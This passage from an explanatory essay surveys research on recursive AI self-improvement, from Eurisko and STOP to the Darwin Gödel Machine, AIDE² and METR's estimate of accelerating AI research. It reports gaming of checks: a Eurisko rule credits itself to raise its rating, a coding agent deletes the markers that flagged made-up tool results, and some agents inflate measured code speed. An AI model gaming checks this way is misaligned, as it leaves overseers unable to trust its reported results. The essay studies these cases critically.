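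Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for language models. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and fix its faults, an ability they call introspection. Using a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, they prove that programs with a limited form of this ability exist, but they don't prove that any language model has it or needs it to keep improving. Their evidence for the conjecture is that models that criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and often get worse if they receive no outside feedback.

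A simpler explanation for that evidence is that the models had no reliable test of whether a revision was better. AlphaZero had such a test and kept improving without any model of its own workings, and natural selection also works without introspection. Neither is a strict counterexample, since the conjecture covers only systems that direct their own changes, but both suggest that good feedback can do much of what Zhang and colleagues expect from introspection.

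### Programs that ran out of steam

For decades, experience suggested that self-improvement does not compound. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that many AI researchers called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because every attempt had stalled at a disappointingly low level. The most cited examples were AM and Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s.

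AM started with basic concepts from set theory and a few hundred rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and judging which were interesting. It rediscovered numbers and then primes. Eurisko also applied its rules of thumb to the rules themselves, so it could in principle get better at discovering things. With Lenat's help, it designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years in a row, but then, like AM, it stopped producing much of interest.

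Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown explained in 1983 why AM had worked at first. It stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp, and a small change to a short Lisp program about sets often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics. For example, dropping one condition from a test of whether two lists are identical turns it into a test of whether they have the same length, which leads to the idea of number. In no-free-lunch terms, the problem of improving AM's own rules lacked the smoothness of its first problem, because small changes to a rule of thumb mostly gave nonsense.

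Eurisko also had trouble with its scoring. One of its rules earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of rules responsible for valuable discoveries.

Hall accepts these failures but rejects the conclusion that every possible machine must fail in the same way. As a structure grows, there are more ways to change it and a smaller share of them help, which is what stopped AM. Evolution faced the same problem but continued past single-celled life. Hall's main example is the scientific community, which keeps learning things that no individual could and has reached no obvious limit. Hall concludes that unlimited improvement is possible but might take a whole community of machines, each as capable as a research scientist.

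These examples show that improvement can continue for a very long time, but not that it speeds up or that a machine can do it alone. Hall similarly argues that people may one day build a machine as intelligent as a person, and that this machine could then build another like itself, without either being able to build anything better.

### What each round returns

Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a program's score by 10 points, and each later round yields r times the gain of the round before. After n rounds the total gain is

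10 × (1 + r + r² + ... + rⁿ⁻¹)

| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 88 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 |

If r is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − r). An r of 0.5 limits the total to twice the first gain, and an r of 0.9 limits it to ten times. If r equals 1, the program improves at a steady rate, and if r is above 1, its improvement accelerates. After five rounds, the totals for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 are only 20 points apart, so a short experiment with noisy scores can't easily distinguish them.

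In practice, r changes. If it starts at 1.1 and falls by 5% each round because the easy improvements run out, the gains grow for two rounds and then shrink. The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure the gains. On a test with a maximum of 100%, the gains must eventually shrink, even if the program is improving at an increasing rate by another measure.

Yudkowsky treats r as the central unknown in the debate over an "intelligence explosion". The statistician I. J. Good introduced that term in 1965 for what might happen once a machine could design better machines than people can. Yudkowsky compares r to the number k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released after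 a delay, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If the undelayed neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The time per round therefore matters as much as r. An AI system that rewrites its own code might complete a round in hours, while a round that requires a new chip factory would take years.

Yudkowsky sets out an argument that r is far below 1. In most search problems, each step of progress takes a multiple of the work the previous step took, so the return on an amount of work w grows only like log w. With base-2 logarithms, a million units of work return about 20. Adding those 20 to the million raises the return by only 0.00003. On this view, self-improvement stalls almost at once.

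His own reply uses human evolution. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he calls this comparison heavily oversimplified. If roughly constant effort keeps producing substantial gains in intelligence, effort that grows with those gains should produce them faster and faster. But selection improved brains from outside, by changing genes, and how hard that was may be a poor guide to how hard it is to improve software.

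The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems already exist and that none of them improves explosively. His main example is science. Its discoveries give scientists better tools, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet progress has been roughly steady because new bottlenecks keep appearing. Nicholas Bloom and fellow economists quantified this for computer chips in 2020. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors per chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a rise of about 7% a year.

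This supports Chollet's view of the past, since better tools alone weren't enough to maintain the pace of progress. But it also suggests that progress, at least in chips, would speed up despite the growing difficulty if AI systems raised total research effort by much more than 7% a year and other inputs kept up.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this and derives a "recursive reproduction number" for AI research, which corresponds to r. In the model, a company with more productive researchers progresses faster, but its reproduction number stays the same, so fast progress isn't evidence of compounding. Compounding can also begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and several companies can reach it together when none could alone. For example, if each of three companies gets back 0.5 of every gain through its own research and 0.3 through each of the other two,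 the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 that no company reaches by itself.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Repeated improvement doesn't prove that r is above zero in this sense, because a search that stays the same can also find one improvement after another. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes asking whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next one.

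STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2023, is an early system that passes this test. It starts with a short program called an improver. Given any other program and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the improver its own code to improve, scoring each version by how well it improved other programs. Each new improver carried out the next round.

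With GPT-4 as the language model, STOP's improvers got better at improving small programs over a handful of rounds and came to use known search methods, such as genetic algorithms. The final improver also did better than the original on tasks not used to select it. The language model itself never changed, so the gains could only have come from better ways of using it. With the weaker GPT-3.5, however, successive improvers got worse. This is what von Neumann's critical size would look like in practice, although comparing so few models can't show where the threshold lies.

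The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025) is named partly after Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine, but it uses tests instead of proofs to evaluate changes. It is a collection of coding agents, each made of ordinary code around a fixed language model. In each round, an agent edits its own code, and the new version joins the collection if it still works. Because the collection keeps weaker agents, a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later.

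After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents also did better than the original with different language models.

To test whether the agents had become better at self-improvement, Zhang's team ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. Scores in this version also rose but levelled off sooner, which is fairly direct evidence that the improved agents made better edits. The evidence comes from very few runs, though, because one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

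When the team asked for a version that would stop making up the results of tools it hadn't run, one agent cheated. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect invented results.

Zhang's team assumed that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at editing itself. Wenyi Wang and colleagues questioned this later in 2025, when they presented the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants become. For example, one agent might solve 50% of the problems and have descendants that average 45%, while another solves 40% and has descendants that average 55%. A search that selects agents by their own scores would pick the first, even though the second has better descendants.

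The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses which agents to develop based on how well their descendants perform. Wang's team reports that it found better coding agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, using less computing time. Its best agent matched the leading human-designed agents when tested with a stronger language model on a separate set of problems. The mismatch they found also means that rising scores are weak evidence about r. A process can select better and better coders while their ability to find the next improvement stays flat or declines.

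### AIDE² and the ignition test

Weco AI, which develops agents for AI research, tested this more thoroughly with a system called AIDE². The company first published results on July 14, 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in full.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars, and tries changes until the money runs out. The tasks include training models and writing algorithms for programming contests. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The system grades each new version by the average quality of its solutions on data that the inner agent never sees, and keeps it if it beats the best grade so far. Because every version has the same budget, a better grade means more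 capability per dollar.

In its main run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own research agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

To check whether the accepted versions had just been lucky, Srikanth and colleagues also tested them on four benchmarks that were not used in selection. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection tests. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the last two accepted rewrites raised the grade without improving the agent on every benchmark.

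Some of the changes were sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, while the final one keeps several approaches going and regularly develops the best solution in a different style. It also sends the language model a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more money for further attempts. Another addition, a rule against picking solutions that scored well by luck, never changed the agent's choice.

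The agents also became less likely to exploit flaws in a score. On 38 tests of code for graphics chips, the share in which an agent raised its code's measured speed without a matching gain in real use fell from 55% to 32%. That drop is encouraging, but the engineers' agent did this in 39%, only about three more tests than the final 32%.

None of this shows compounding, because the engineers' agent did all the rewriting in the main run, and the agents it improved never took over that job. The successes also didn't come any faster, with five in the first 47 steps and two in the remaining 52.

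Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They started from the discovered agent, taken from step 47, and ran the outer loop for 50 steps, three times with that same agent doing the rewriting and three times with the engineers' agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, so the discovered agent was evidently able to do the job. Its runs got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but three runs each are too few to show whether it was better.

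A clear answer would take a lot of computing. Suppose final grades typically vary by 0.01 from run to run and the true difference between the agents is 0.005. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 63 runs with each agent. At four days per run, all 126 runs would take about 500 days if done one after another.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, September 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. It also finds that existing studies don't yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement", and identifies the quality of feedback as one of the main constraints.

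### Feedback through a whole company

The language model stayed fixed in all of these experiments, which probably limits the gains. Improving the model takes large amounts of computing power and, so far, people. The nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. But models already do much of the work at AI companies, so a company's researchers, computers and models together form a system that improves itself.

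METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

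The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR considers two possible explanations for the lower figure, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

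METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the argument, because Anthropic redacted that analysis and most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted the evidence to keep it from competitors.

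A faster pace could have other causes. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated. It attributes this to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. A new method like that can speed up progress even if people do all the research. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

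If AI assistance has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If methods used to supply 60% of progress and computing power still contributes the same 40, doubling the total means raising the contribution from methods to 160. Methods must then improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

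Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra guesses that it now takes about 10 times as much, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, though people can easily misjudge this.

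Whether such a speed-up compounds depends on how much each improvement in the models adds to it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the Epoch index makes research over 15% more productive. Its very rough calculation for the previous two years gives a gain of about 9% per point, even assuming that AI made researchers four times as productive in that time, which the paper considers very likely too high.

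Cotra's tenfold figure would change that result, because spread over the same number of points it comes to about 15% per point, almost exactly at the threshold. But AI models have gained more points since then, which lowers the per-point figure. Both estimates also rest on simple models with uncertain inputs, so they are not enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

The coming year's pace should be more informative. By Cotra's reasoning, ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at twice its old rate. If that help levelled off at ten times, progress would gradually slow. A pace well above double, without a matching rise in computing power, would be much stronger evidence of compounding than the doubling itself.
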